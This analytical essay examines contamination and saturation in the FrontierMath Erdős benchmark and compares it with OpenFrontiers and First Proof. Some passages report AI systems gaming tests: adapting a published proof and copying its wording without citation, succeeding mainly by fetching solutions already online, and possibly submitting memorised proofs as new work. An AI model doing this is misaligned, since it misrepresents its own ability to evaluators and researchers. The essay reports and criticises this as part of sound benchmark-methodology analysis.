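The conclusion depends on when a model's training ended. Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, the date after which they say the training data contain little or nothing. Outsiders can't check this date, and a developer may train a model further on newer material. This hardly matters for the first five models, because Epoch AI published their scores on 1 September, so all five existed by August. The conjectures were still open then, so the models could not have learned a published solution even if their stated cutoffs were badly wrong.

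The cutoff does matter for later models. As of 29 October 2026, the latest published cutoff of any model tested on Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark was June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the conjectures. But newer models already existed: *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) dates GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-27B to August and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to September, using the release date where a developer had published no cutoff.

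A model could also look up a solution during the test, but the harness has no network access and its archive of papers stops in 2022.

The second step is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that something does not exist. After AI systems had solved problem 728, a forum participant called KoishiChan looked for an earlier solution and found none, despite having often found one for other problems that AI had supposedly solved. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* notes that an earlier solution could still exist, since no search can rule that out. Nor can a search rule out earlier solutions to the 68 conjectures.

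### What a model may already know

Tao writes of "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature", which implies that contamination can be partial. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a whole solution from its training data. Towards the other end, it combines known results and techniques in a new way.

A success is worthless as evidence only if the training data contained a complete solution. A model that repeats that solution has shown that it can remember and perhaps translate into Lean, but not that it can solve the problem.

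Knowing partial results and methods is a normal part of research. Before Astra proved problem 548, mathematicians had an easy proof that twice the conjectured number of edges guarantees that a graph contains every tree with k vertices, and had proved the full conjecture in many special cases. Astra had probably learned much of this in training, but a human specialist would have known it too. Epoch AI supplies an archive of papers so that models can use earlier work. A model that knows everything in print about a problem and finds the missing step has solved the problem.

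Earlier work can still make a result less impressive than it looks. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem similar to one that the problem's contributor, Richard Schwartz, had already solved in print. Three of the four systems solved the new problem, all by adapting his published proof. Several of the solutions borrowed his terminology, labels and wording, sometimes line by line, without citing his paper. The organizers remarked that a human who submitted such a solution would have been flagged for plagiarism. On FrontierMath Erdős, a Lean proof obtained this way would earn full credit, because Comparator checks neither novelty nor citations.

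A forgotten solution is more troublesome because it means the problem was never open. The solution may appear in a paper that never mentions Erdős, or be stated in different terminology, like the 1981 remark that answers problem 1089. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* notes that mathematicians have wasted considerable effort on Erdős problems that somebody had already solved.

Even people working on a problem can miss such a solution. First Proof's organizers had to drop two candidate problems after contributors tested them on AI models. A model immediately reduced one to a known result, and an AI search found a reference from which the answer to the other quickly followed. Yao and colleagues had checked each problem in their collection of recently solved problems for earlier solutions, but they still found one on a second review whose answer was already in the literature.

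If one of the 68 conjectures has a forgotten solution, a model that has read it could score a point without any new mathematics, and the Lean proof would look no different. The model would still have to recognise that the old result applies, which no specialist had managed. A forgotten solution seems unlikely for most of the 68, because such solutions tend to turn up for questions that few people cared about, and most of these conjectures have had decades of attention. AI literature searches like the one in October 2025 have also removed some wrongly labelled problems from Bloom's list.

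### Solutions that a developer keeps to itself

The argument from openness doesn't cover a fourth possibility, that a developer solves a conjecture privately and trains its next model on the solution. Everyone else would still believe the problem was open, and the new model's knowledge cutoff might not show that the solution was in its training data. No company is known to have done this and then had the model scored on the same problems.

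The first half of the scenario has happened, however. In September 2026 OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, in less than a month of training according to Business Standard. The company didn't say which problems they were or when it would publish the results, according to International Business Times. The results it published on 6 October included solutions to many of the 68 conjectures. So for a while OpenAI had solutions to problems that the rest of the world considered open. Anyone who scored a new OpenAI model during that time would have had to trust that its training data did not include those solutions.

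The additional attempts suggest that Astra's successes in August do not have a similar explanation. Astra proved problem 126 by three different arguments, two of which gave weaker results than the third. A model that had memorised a solution would more likely have repeated the same one each time, presumably the strongest. Astra also failed on problem 548 in two of three attempts. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model trained on a solution could retain a useful idea from it without being able to recite it.

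Yao and colleagues guard against this kind of contamination with a strict rule. They exclude a problem from a model's score if an earlier model from the same developer supplied the key mathematics, even if the solution came out after the newer model's cutoff. They reason that the newer model has in effect seen the solution. The rule may exclude some problems unnecessarily, since a developer does not have to train on everything its models produce. It also works only for solutions that the developer has made public.

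### Keeping the questions secret

Epoch AI's original FrontierMath, now called Tiers 1–4, relies on secrecy instead. Secrecy need not expire on a particular date, but it depends on who has access.

OpenAI funded the creation of Tiers 1–4. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has exclusive access to 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch AI keeps the other 20 to itself. If an OpenAI model did much better on the 28 than on the 20, that would suggest that OpenAI had trained the model on those 28, deliberately or not.

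GPT-5.2 Pro did better on the problems that OpenAI did not have. It solved 10 of those 20 (50%), compared with 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had (18%). Epoch AI found no evidence of over-fitting, which here means tuning the model to the particular questions OpenAI had seen.

That conclusion is fair, but the comparison is a weak test. If the two sets were equally hard for the model and access made no difference, a gap this large in favour of the held-out problems would occur only about 2% of the time. So the held-out problems were probably easier, and that difference in difficulty could have hidden a modest benefit from access to the other 28.

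Anyone without access to a benchmark's private problems has to take the results on trust. A leak could go unnoticed, because a model that has learned the answers may look the same as one that is good at mathematics. Each time Epoch AI tests a company's model over the internet, it has to send the questions to that company's servers. Testing a model on a public open problem doesn't reveal any private information.

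### Using questions newer than the model

Other benchmarks keep replacing their questions, because a model cannot have memorised a question and answer that appeared after its training ended. Yao and colleagues mention LiveBench and MathArena, which take new questions from recent competitions and papers. LemmaBench and arXivMath draw on recent mathematics papers, and *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) notes that the makers of both cite the high risk of contamination as a reason.

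A new question helps only until developers train models on later data, so benchmark makers have to keep finding replacements. Changing the questions also makes scores harder to compare over time. If one model gets 60% in March and another gets 70% on a different set in September, the second model may be better or the September questions may be easier. A new question can also resemble an old one whose answer is in the training data.

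*OpenFrontiers* applies the same idea to research problems. It contains 110 problems that mathematicians or AI systems solved during 2026, and a model has to find and formalize a solution that appeared after its cutoff. The solution often came from the developer of the model being tested. AI systems are credited with the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 problems, and OpenAI's models are among those credited for 46 of them.

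Yao and colleagues tested seven models on 40 of the solved problems. When they removed the problems that each model might have seen in some form, few remained for some models. For models with a cutoff at the end of June, 32 problems remained if the developer had solved none of the 40, 30 if the developer was Anthropic, and 15 if it was OpenAI. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose cutoff they dated to September, 5 remained.

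The tests also showed how much existing solutions help. No model solved more than 7 of the 40 problems without access to outside sources, but the best solved 27 with access to the live web. Of the 181 successes with web access, 167 came from attempts that had fetched a published solution. On Problem 152 on Bloom's list, for example, AI agents failed in all 28 runs without the live web and succeeded in 11 of 14 runs with it. In each successful run, the agent first opened the problem's page or its discussion thread, which links to a public Lean proof.

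### Solved but unpublished: First Proof

First Proof uses new questions with secret solutions. The contributors have already solved their problems, so referees know that each one is solvable and can compare answers with the contributors' solutions. A solution cannot be in any training data as long as the contributors keep it private.

To keep the problems private, contributors to the second batch agreed not to discuss them with any AI system except under zero data retention, which means the company does not keep the conversation. They also promised not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026. The organizers used the same arrangement to test the candidate problems on several models for up to 30 minutes, and none of the models solved any of the ten problems chosen for the test. They left out GPT-5.5 Pro because it was not available with zero data retention.

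In First Proof's third batch, each system got one attempt at every problem and no further interaction (*Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). The organizers ran the systems themselves between 2 and 5 October 2026, with a limit of 24 hours each. About 30 expert referees then graded the solutions without knowing which system had produced them, giving separate scores for correctness, exposition and crediting earlier work.

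*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and that a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. Negative scores were meant to make submitting a wrong proof worse than submitting nothing. A wrong proof takes an expert time to read, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this scoring design makes that burden part of the test.

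| System | Models it uses | Web search | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and models from three companies | Yes | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | No | 0 |

Siege, which Anthropic supplied, declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. Humanize was the only system built on an open-weight model. First Proof reports that all of Humanize's solutions contained major errors and that its run cost about $2,000, slightly more than ProofCouncil's and far more than Astra's.

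Three of the systems could search the web, which would have ruined the test if any of the solutions had been online. But web access also let them use earlier work as a mathematician would, and the referees judged how well the systems credited it. The referees found the citations adequate in only 4 of Astra's 10 solutions and in 7 of ProofCouncil's. FrontierMath Erdős does not grade citations.

First Proof's main weakness is that each batch of problems can be used for only one round. The organizers published the problems, the human solutions and the AI solutions on 14 October, so models trained later may have seen them all. They plan another batch for January 2027, which will need ten more unpublished results and a new round of refereeing. An open conjecture can be reused, because if five models fail on it, it is just as good a test for the sixth.

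### What publishing the questions permits

Epoch AI published Lean statements of all 68 problems and the code for running the test. The questions were already public on Bloom's site, and publishing them again could not reveal an answer that nobody had. This would be risky for a benchmark with an answer key, because anyone who has the questions can work out the answers and post them. Publication also lets experts check the Lean statements for mistakes and lets anyone with the money repeat a run.

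But publication also lets developers practise, because they know exactly which conjectures count and can use Comparator to judge any number of attempts automatically. A developer could plausibly train a model specifically for these 68, though none is known to have done so.

A mild form of contamination would be to train a model on topics that come up often in the benchmark. Seven of the conjectures concern Sidon sets, so a developer could have its model formalize the known theorems about them beforehand. The model would then spend less of its $300 budget on background and more on the conjecture itself. The improvement would be real but limited to those topics, so the score would be a poorer guide to how the model does elsewhere in mathematics.

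In a more extreme form, a developer would attempt the same conjecture repeatedly. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of resolving it in one attempt. A thousand attempts at $300 each would cost $300,000 and yield about ten proofs. If the developer trained the model on those proofs, it might then succeed almost every time in a scored attempt. The benchmark would record a cost of at most $300 and omit the $300,000 spent beforehand. This is another case of a private solution, here reached by deliberate practice. But unlike a developer that trains on a leaked answer key, this one would have settled an important open problem.

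Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check answers for FrontierMath: Open Problems, which would allow such practice. OpenAI is the only buyer so far, and it may use the programs for training or only to test its own models. The checker for FrontierMath Erdős is free.

Some mathematicians object to testing AI on open problems for a different reason. In September 2026, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter warning that AI companies which treat open problems as benchmarks risk closing off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues had added their names by the time of OpenAI's October release, according to Hindustan Times. A benchmark with a public list of important conjectures could add to that risk, even if its scores are sound.

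For the models tested in August, the protection against memorised solutions was about as strong as a public test can offer. It did not depend on secrecy, and only a forgotten or privately held solution could have undermined it. The protection weakens for each conjecture once somebody publishes a solution, because later models may learn it. Publication is visible, unlike a leak from a secret test, so Epoch AI can tell which conjectures are affected and from when.

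## What happens when a problem is solved

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures (a quarter) had solutions that later models might learn in training. Epoch AI lists these conjectures on the benchmark's page, and any fair comparison between old and new models has to take that list into account.

### The record of solved conjectures

The record includes every conjecture that anyone has solved, with or without AI, and sorts the solutions into three categories. "Benchmark run" is for solutions from official runs under the standard limits. "Other Epoch attempts" is for solutions from Epoch's additional attempts with larger budgets or other settings. "Outside Epoch" is for everyone else's solutions, whether by a mathematician or an AI company. Only benchmark runs count toward a model's score.

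GPT-6 Astra solved 5 of the 17 problems before the benchmark appeared. Adamczewski and Bloom count problems 74 and 126 toward its score, but not 1, 548 or 571.

That left 63 open conjectures on 1 September, and 12 more had solutions eight weeks later. Most of those probably came from OpenAI's 6 October release, which Epoch AI says solved "many of the problems at once". The group updates the record by hand, so recent solutions may be missing. On 23 November, the page still showed the 29 October version.

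The 17 solutions come from different systems with different budgets, and nobody knows how many outside attempts failed, so they do not amount to a score of 25%.

Solutions from outside Epoch AI may also be less reliable than its own. Epoch AI's successes have all passed Comparator, but a mathematician who solved a conjecture would normally publish the proof in prose. Only some of OpenAI's October results came with a Lean proof, and thezvi points out that the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew had none. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions to only 63% of its 372 problems, and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

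Checking whether a proof establishes the right statement is easier for the 68 conjectures than for most of OpenAI's results, because each conjecture already has a trusted Lean statement. Anyone can adapt a published Lean proof to that statement and run Comparator on it. A solution in prose needs a referee. If it turns out to be wrong, Epoch AI can mark the conjecture as open again, though some models may by then have learned useful ideas from the failed proof.

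### Retiring problems or keeping them

Epoch AI handles solved problems differently in its other benchmark of unsolved mathematics, FrontierMath: Open Problems. That benchmark tallies what AI has discovered so far, so Epoch AI retires a problem once AI has solved it, because later AI solutions would not be new discoveries. It also removes problems that humans solve. Before launch, it dropped a problem it had already accepted because a human solution appeared.

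FrontierMath Erdős is meant to compare individual models, so new models are still tested on all 68 conjectures, including those already solved. But a later model's raw score could include solutions it remembers from training as well as ones it discovers. A model trained on all 17 solutions could in principle reproduce them and score 25% without finding anything new, compared with 3% for Astra.

The record adds to this risk because, for its own successes, Epoch AI links to the Lean proof and the transcript where it has published them. The transcript shows the full attempt, including the model's reasoning and the code it ran. Mathematicians need this material to understand how the model found the proof. But the proof has already passed Comparator, so a later model could submit it as its own answer.

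### Removing what a model may have seen

Epoch AI proposes correcting for this afterwards by removing conjectures solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the remaining ones, called the filtered set. No model tested by 29 October needed the correction, because the latest published cutoff among them was June 2026.

Suppose that Epoch AI tests a model with a cutoff of 1 November 2026, and that nobody solved another conjecture in the last days of October. The 17 solved conjectures drop out of the benchmark, and 51 remain. Epoch AI does not have to retest the earlier models, because it already knows their result on each conjecture. Their scores change as follows.

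| Latest cutoff among the models compared | Conjectures removed | Conjectures left | GPT-6 Astra | Each of the other four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 0 | 68 | 2 of 68 | 0 of 68 |
| 2 September 2026 | 5 | 63 | 0 of 63 | 0 of 63 |
| 1 November 2026 | 17 | 51 | 0 of 51 | 0 of 51 |

Astra's score drops to zero because the filtered set excludes all solved conjectures, including the ones Astra solved. Any other model tested before November would also score 0 out of 51, however good it is, because anything it had resolved would be on the record and therefore excluded.

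The latest cutoff in a comparison determines which problems are used to score every model. If a model with a February 2027 cutoff is added, every problem solved by then must be removed, including any that the November model resolved, so the November model's score also falls to zero. A filtered score therefore means little without the date of its problem set. Two models with June cutoffs should still be compared on all 68 conjectures, even if a newer model has since been tested.

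The smaller set also gives less precise scores. If a model resolves no conjectures, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true success rate extends up to about 5% with 68 conjectures and about 7% with 51.

A filtered comparison can still be useful. If the November model resolves three of the 51 remaining conjectures, it has resolved three that no earlier model did in its benchmark run and that nobody is known to have solved by the cutoff. The filtered set is also a reasonable way to compare two new models, as long as neither model's successes helped decide which conjectures to remove.

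### How the filter favours the newer model

The comparison between the new model and Astra is less fair, because the filter deletes Astra's successes and keeps its failures.

Suppose that the new model is as good as Astra. Both have a 50% chance of resolving each of ten particular conjectures within the budget, and no chance of resolving the other 58. Astra takes the test first and resolves five of the ten on average. Those five are published and removed. The new model then attempts the remaining five and resolves 2.5 of them on average. Astra scores zero on those five because they are the ones it failed to resolve, so the new model appears to be ahead even though the two are equally good.

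This can affect whether a difference looks statistically significant. If one model has resolved nothing, another needs at least six resolutions to pass the usual test. If the new model resolves exactly six of the 51 problems, p = 0.03. But if it would have failed on problems 74 and 126, which the filter removed, then the new model alone resolved six conjectures and Astra alone resolved two. That gives p = 0.29, which is almost no evidence of a difference. If the new model could have resolved 74 and 126 by itself, p remains 0.03. Resolving them now would not show that it could have, since it may have read the solutions.

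None of this affects the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 or the two Claude Fable models, which resolved no problems even before filtering.

Epoch AI could reduce the bias by running an older model again on each of the 51 conjectures, which would cost up to $15,300. In the example above, Astra would then resolve 2.5 of the remaining five on average, and the new model's lead would disappear. This works only if the same conjectures are easy for both models. If Astra were better at graph theory and the new model at number theory, the filter would already have removed some of the graph theory problems that suited Astra, and the second run would not include them.

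The bias is probably small for Astra, because Epoch AI has in effect already made many of these fresh attempts. It ran Astra on 56 of the 63 conjectures that Astra never resolved, two to five times each. At least 44 of the 51 conjectures in the filtered set must be among those 56. Astra would therefore probably score close to zero again on the filtered set in a new run. We would not have this evidence for a future model that had attempted each conjecture only once.

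A newer model also starts with more mathematics in its training data. The methods that solved a conjecture remain available after the conjecture is removed. Astra's proof of problem 571, about which exponents occur for bipartite graphs, might contain ideas that help with the two parts of problem 713, which were still open in September. OpenAI's October release also includes general tools, such as a manuscript proving that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the distribution of the primes, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. According to Leech and colleagues, many results that used to depend on an unproved assumption now hold without one. A model trained on this work may resolve a number theory conjecture that Astra could not have resolved. The resolution would be real, but some of the credit would belong to the newer literature.

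Although the new model's lead over Astra may be overstated, its own score understates what it would have achieved on the original list. Nobody had resolved the remaining conjectures by the cutoff, so they are probably harder on average than the ones that were removed. Suppose a model could resolve ten of the original 68, or 14.7%, without having seen any solutions. If eight of those ten are among the 17 that were removed, it scores only 2 out of 51, or 3.9%.

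### Where the rule can leak

The rule depends on a model's training cutoff, but developers publish a knowledge cutoff, which may differ. Developers usually train a model on a very large collection of text and then on selected problems and feedback, and the published date may describe only the first stage. A set of practice problems compiled in September could include the Lean proof of problem 548 even if the text collection ended in June.

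A model's release date is a safer limit, because a model cannot have trained on something published after its release unless the developer later updated it. Yao and colleagues use the release date when a developer has published no cutoff. If they used it for every model, a model released in mid-November with a June cutoff would not be scored on any of the 17 solved conjectures, although it might not have seen a solution to any of them. Epoch AI could report the model's scores on the 17 and the 51 separately. If it resolved many of the 17 and none of the 51, readers would have reason to suspect that it had seen solutions, although the 17 may also be easier.

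The solution date can be as uncertain as the cutoff date. For a solution from OpenAI's October release, the relevant date for other companies' models is the publication date. For OpenAI's own models, it is the date OpenAI found the solution, which outsiders may not know.

The hardest case is a model related to one that found a solution. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it was working to release the model that had produced the October results. If that model comes out with a June cutoff, the date rule would exclude no conjectures, and Epoch AI would test it on all 68, including many the model had already solved.

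If OpenAI kept its solutions out of the model's training data, this would be a fair test, and a demanding one, because the model would have to find each proof again and write it in Lean for $300. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for an average October result was worth between $100 and $1,000. If OpenAI did train the model on those solutions, the score would partly measure memory, even though the cutoff date would be the same.

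The *OpenFrontiers* rule excludes any problem that the same developer's earlier models solved, so nobody has to know which case applies. On the Erdős list, a later OpenAI model would not be scored on the five conjectures that Astra solved or any others that the October release solved. An Anthropic model with a June cutoff could still be scored on all 68. The two models' scores would then cover different sets, and a fair comparison would have to use only the conjectures in both.

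The published *OpenFrontiers* results show how comparing models on different sets of problems can mislead. Without web access, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 4 of the 15 problems that counted for it (27%), and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 3 of its 30 (10%). On the full set of 40 solved problems, they scored 7 and 4, a much smaller relative gap. Yao and colleagues sensibly report counts with their denominators instead of percentages.

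### Evidence from rediscovery tests

*OpenFrontiers* also offers some evidence on how easily models solve problems whose solutions have recently appeared. Each of its seven models ran as an agent and had three hours to submit a Lean proof, which two independent programs checked. The agents worked under three conditions: with no outside sources, with an archive of material published before 6 January 2026, and with the live web. The archive ended a week before the earliest solution appeared.

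In the first round, each agent could stop at any time, and many stopped early. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two GPT models typically stopped within about four minutes, though they had three hours. Yao and colleagues then tried resuming the session and telling the agent how much time it had left. The best result rose from 3 to 7 of the 40 solved problems without outside sources, and from 15 to 27 with the live web. The archive made no consistent difference.

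Seven out of 40 may still overstate the agents' ability. Across both rounds, the agents produced 53 successful proofs without the live web, and 44 of them were for the same three problems. People had solved all three with short constructions, and *OpenFrontiers* rated them lower in importance than the rest. Of the 21 problems with the top rating for importance, the agents solved only one, and only once. Bloom chose the 68 Erdős conjectures for their importance and difficulty, so they probably resemble those 21 more than the three easy ones.

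The same data allow a rough check for memorised solutions. If they were a large factor, a model should do better on the problems excluded for it, because a solution had appeared before its cutoff or had come from a related model. In the second round, again without outside sources, the seven models together solved 13 of the 133 problems that counted for them, or 10%. They solved only 6 of the 147 excluded ones, or 4%. (Each problem appears once for each model.)

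That is reassuring, but published solutions could still be an issue for FrontierMath Erdős. The excluded problems may have been harder, which could hide a modest benefit from having seen a solution. For some models, the exclusions were based on a release date, so those models may have finished training before the solutions came out. The seven models also did not include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Fable model, which might have memorized more. Still, the result suggests that a later model won't necessarily score the point on a problem just because its solution has been published.

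Of the 40 solved problems, 34 had a public Lean proof, but no model solved more than 27, even with live web access. A model taking the Erdős test has no web access, so to use a public proof, it would have to remember the proof well enough to reconstruct it in Lean.

### What solved conjectures are still good for

All 68 conjectures remain a valid test for any model with a cutoff before the first solution, apart from the possible leaks. The 17 solved ones are now a better test for such models, because mathematicians know that each can be proved or disproved. When Astra failed on the 12 that were solved after 1 September, some of them might have been independent of Lean's axioms and therefore impossible to prove or disprove. The solutions, if correct, rule out that explanation.

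A published Lean proof also shows how much formalization the solution required. If the proof is short and a model failed to find it, the model probably lacked the idea. If it runs to hundreds of thousands of lines, even a model with the right idea might have used up its budget formalizing it. Epoch AI could use the solved conjectures to study how success depends on the budget without paying for attempts at impossible tasks.

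Evaluators can also use solved conjectures to test formalization separately. They could give a model a published prose proof and ask it to write the proof in Lean. Comparing the result with an ordinary attempt at the same conjecture would help separate the ability to find a proof from the ability to formalize it, which the benchmark score combines. The formalization test would work even for models that had already seen the prose proof, provided that no Lean version was public before their training ended.

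Epoch AI argues that later models' failures, at least, remain informative. If a new model fails on a conjecture that an older one resolved, the new model is presumably weaker at mathematics. Contamination cannot explain the failure, because having read the solution should only have made the task easier.

A newer model's failure on a solved problem is more informative if the older model solved it reliably. Astra proved problem 548 in one of three attempts, and that proof cost $363. An equally good model would probably fail on it with a $300 limit, as Astra did in the benchmark run. A failure on problem 1 or 571 would also mean little under the standard limits, because every success on those problems cost more than $300.

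Problems 74 and 126 are better tests. Astra disproved problem 74 in all six attempts, each for less than $300. If its chance of success were only 60%, it would succeed six times in a row less than 5% of the time, so its chance is probably higher. It also proved problem 126 in all four attempts. A later model that failed on both would probably be worse than Astra at these two problems, at least on the same budget.

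These failures can also help correct the filtered comparison. If the November model resolved six of the 51 remaining conjectures but failed on 74 and 126, Epoch AI could add those two back as successes for Astra alone, making the result six to two. If it resolved both, nobody could tell whether it had found the proofs or remembered them. A new line of argument would be some evidence of independent work, but an expert would have to read the Lean code to notice it.

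## Why hard open problems resist saturation, and for how long

Even if no solution ever reached a model's training data, a test could still stop being useful because models became too good at it. This happened to Epoch AI's original FrontierMath, now called Tiers 1–4, in less than two years.

### From 2% to 98%

In November 2024 Epoch AI tested six leading models on FrontierMath, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that by October 2025 models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, an extra set of exceptionally difficult problems. GPT-6 Astra then scored 98% on Tier 4. On 22 September 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry,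 2026) reported that Astra had also solved the last unsolved Tier 4 problem.

Tier 4 now has 43 problems, and the 41 that are not public are used for scoring. A model that solves 40 of them scores 98%, so the test can show almost no improvement beyond that. *SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026) notes that FrontierMath's maintainers consider Tier 4 saturated.

The difficulty of a test like this is limited because somebody has to know the answers. The harder FrontierMath problems take a specialist several days. Once a model can do that much work, nearly all the problems come within its reach at about the same time.

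Mistakes in the answer key made the saturation harder to see. At launch, Epoch AI's second reviews found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed a true rate of 10% to be safe. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) puts the final figure at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems, removed another 12, and released the corrected version on 12 June.

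Errors in the answer key lower the highest score a model can get with correct answers. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, a model that made no mistakes would have scored about 67%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on Tiers 1–3 would have been three quarters of the real maximum. The errors may also have led Epoch AI to overestimate how much difficulty was left. In October 2025 it estimated that at least 30% of the problems were out of reach for models at the time, and attributed only a third of that share to errors. Fatal errors in a third of the problems could explain the whole share.

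### Reasons to expect more from the Erdős list

According to the summary on Epoch AI's list of its math publications, Greg Burnham proposed in May 2026 that any successor to tests of this kind must give up at least one of four things: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who outperform the models. FrontierMath Erdős is text-only and easy to grade, but its tasks are not short and no expert has solved its problems.

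Bloom could therefore choose problems with no upper limit on difficulty. Problem 242, for example, is the conjecture that for every whole number n greater than 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions with numerator 1, as in 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Single cases are easy to check, but nobody had a proof for all n when Bloom drew up the list. Several others, such as problem 508 about colouring the plane, are among the best-known questions in their fields.

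But having no upper limit doesn't guarantee that many of the 68 are extremely hard. We can judge an open problem's difficulty only by people's failures to solve it, and Adamczewski and Bloom concede that some of theirs may have surprisingly simple solutions. Astra's proof of Problem 548, which had been open since 1962, takes only a few paragraphs. If any of the conjectures are independent of Lean's axioms, that would lower the highest possible score by an unknown amount.

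The problems have no answer key, so they avoid the kind of error that affected FrontierMath, but a misstated conjecture can do similar damage. If the 68 statements had the same error rate as the audited ones in Google DeepMind's library, about five would be impossible to prove as written or weaker than intended. The true number may well be lower because Bloom selected or reviewed every statement, but FrontierMath's history is a reason not to trust early estimates too much. The Lean statements have the clear advantage of being public, whereas FrontierMath's errors went uncorrected for 19 months in a set of problems that few people could see.

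The remaining reason for optimism that the benchmark will resist saturation is that specialists had failed for decades to solve most of the 68 problems, unlike the neglected questions on Bloom's site. But the time a problem has gone unsolved by humans has been a poor guide to how long AI will take to solve it. Understanding AI recounts that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, might come in 2050. Expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

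### When the problems are too hard

A test can also fail at the bottom of its scale. When four of five models score zero, the test can't rank those four, even if they differ a great deal. This is called a floor effect, and it is the statistical mirror image of saturation. A problem helps separate two models only if one solves it and the other doesn't. The table shows how often this would happen, on average, when two models each attempt 68 problems once.

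| Difficulty | Weaker model's chance per problem | Stronger model's chance per problem | Solved only by the weaker | Solved only by the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 1% | 3% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Medium | 30% | 50% | 10 | 24 |
| Very easy | 97% | 99% | 0.7 | 2.0 |

On the very hard problems, the stronger model is three times as good, but a typical result is two successes to none, which could easily be luck. On the medium problems, a split as uneven as 24 to 10 would occur only about 2% of the time if the models were equally good.

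Adding easier problems would therefore help, but it would take many of them. If half of the 68 were of medium difficulty and the rest very hard, the typical split would be about 13 to 5, which equally good models would produce roughly one time in ten. The problems also need to be well spread in difficulty, unlike those in the *OpenFrontiers* tests, where most of the proofs found without the live web were for the same three easy problems.

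The other drawback of a mixed list is that its total is harder to interpret, since five points could mean five neglected questions or five famous conjectures. To address this, Epoch AI sorts the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems into tiers of significance. In an August 2026 comment thread on Understanding AI, a writer noted that AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones. A tiered list can measure such early progress and still have its hardest problems left for later models. FrontierMath Erdős has only the top tier, so each success is impressive, but the scores don't distinguish between weaker models.

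A larger budget would raise some scores, but probably not by much. If the trend in *OEIS Open* held here, raising the limit from $300 to $3,000 would add about seven conjectures. Astra's record suggests a smaller gain, from two conjectures to about three in a well-funded run. There is no evidence either way for the four models that scored zero, because Epoch AI made additional attempts only with Astra.

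### Two ways of wearing out

FrontierMath Erdős will be saturated if models start resolving nearly all of its 68 conjectures in their benchmark runs. Astra's result of 3% is far from that. But the benchmark also loses value whenever somebody solves one of its conjectures elsewhere, because its rules exclude solved conjectures from comparisons with later models. By 29 October 2026, people had already solved a quarter of them elsewhere.

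The list could run out of usable conjectures before any model scores well on it. AI companies can work on a conjecture with unreleased models and spend far more than $300. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which isn't one of the 68, ran to 17 million lines of Lean. At ten tokens a line, writing out that proof would cost about $8,500 at GPT-6 Astra's prices. A solution that expensive would remove a conjecture from later comparisons even though no model could have produced it in a benchmark run.

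An ordinary benchmark is most informative when scores lie between perhaps 20% and 80% and differ widely between models. A list of open problems may never produce such scores. Once a conjecture is within reach of the best models, someone is likely to solve it and publish the solution, which removes it from the filtered set for newer models. The remaining problems are those the best systems have so far failed to solve. A series of new models could therefore all score close to zero on a shrinking set, even while AI was getting much better at mathematics.

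The set also measures success rates less precisely as it shrinks. With 20 conjectures left, a score of zero would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 17%. A model would need to resolve six conjectures, or 30% of the list, to be clearly better than one that resolved none.

### How long the supply might last

Seventeen solutions in two months is a rate of 8.5 a month. If that rate held, the other 51 conjectures would last six more months, until the end of April 2027. If instead a quarter of the remaining conjectures were solved every two months, half of the original 68 would be solved by late January 2027 and about 12 would remain at the end of August.

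Both estimates are too pessimistic in one respect, because Astra had already solved five of the 17 problems when the benchmark appeared. Only 12 were solved in September and October, or six a month. At that pace, the remaining 51 would last eight and a half months.

Even this corrected rate depends heavily on one event, since most of the 12 probably came from OpenAI's release of 6 October. If ten did, everyone else solved two in two months, and at that rate the other 51 would last more than four years. The problems could last anywhere from a few months to several years, depending on when the next release of this size comes, and a single release gives almost no basis for estimating how often to expect one.

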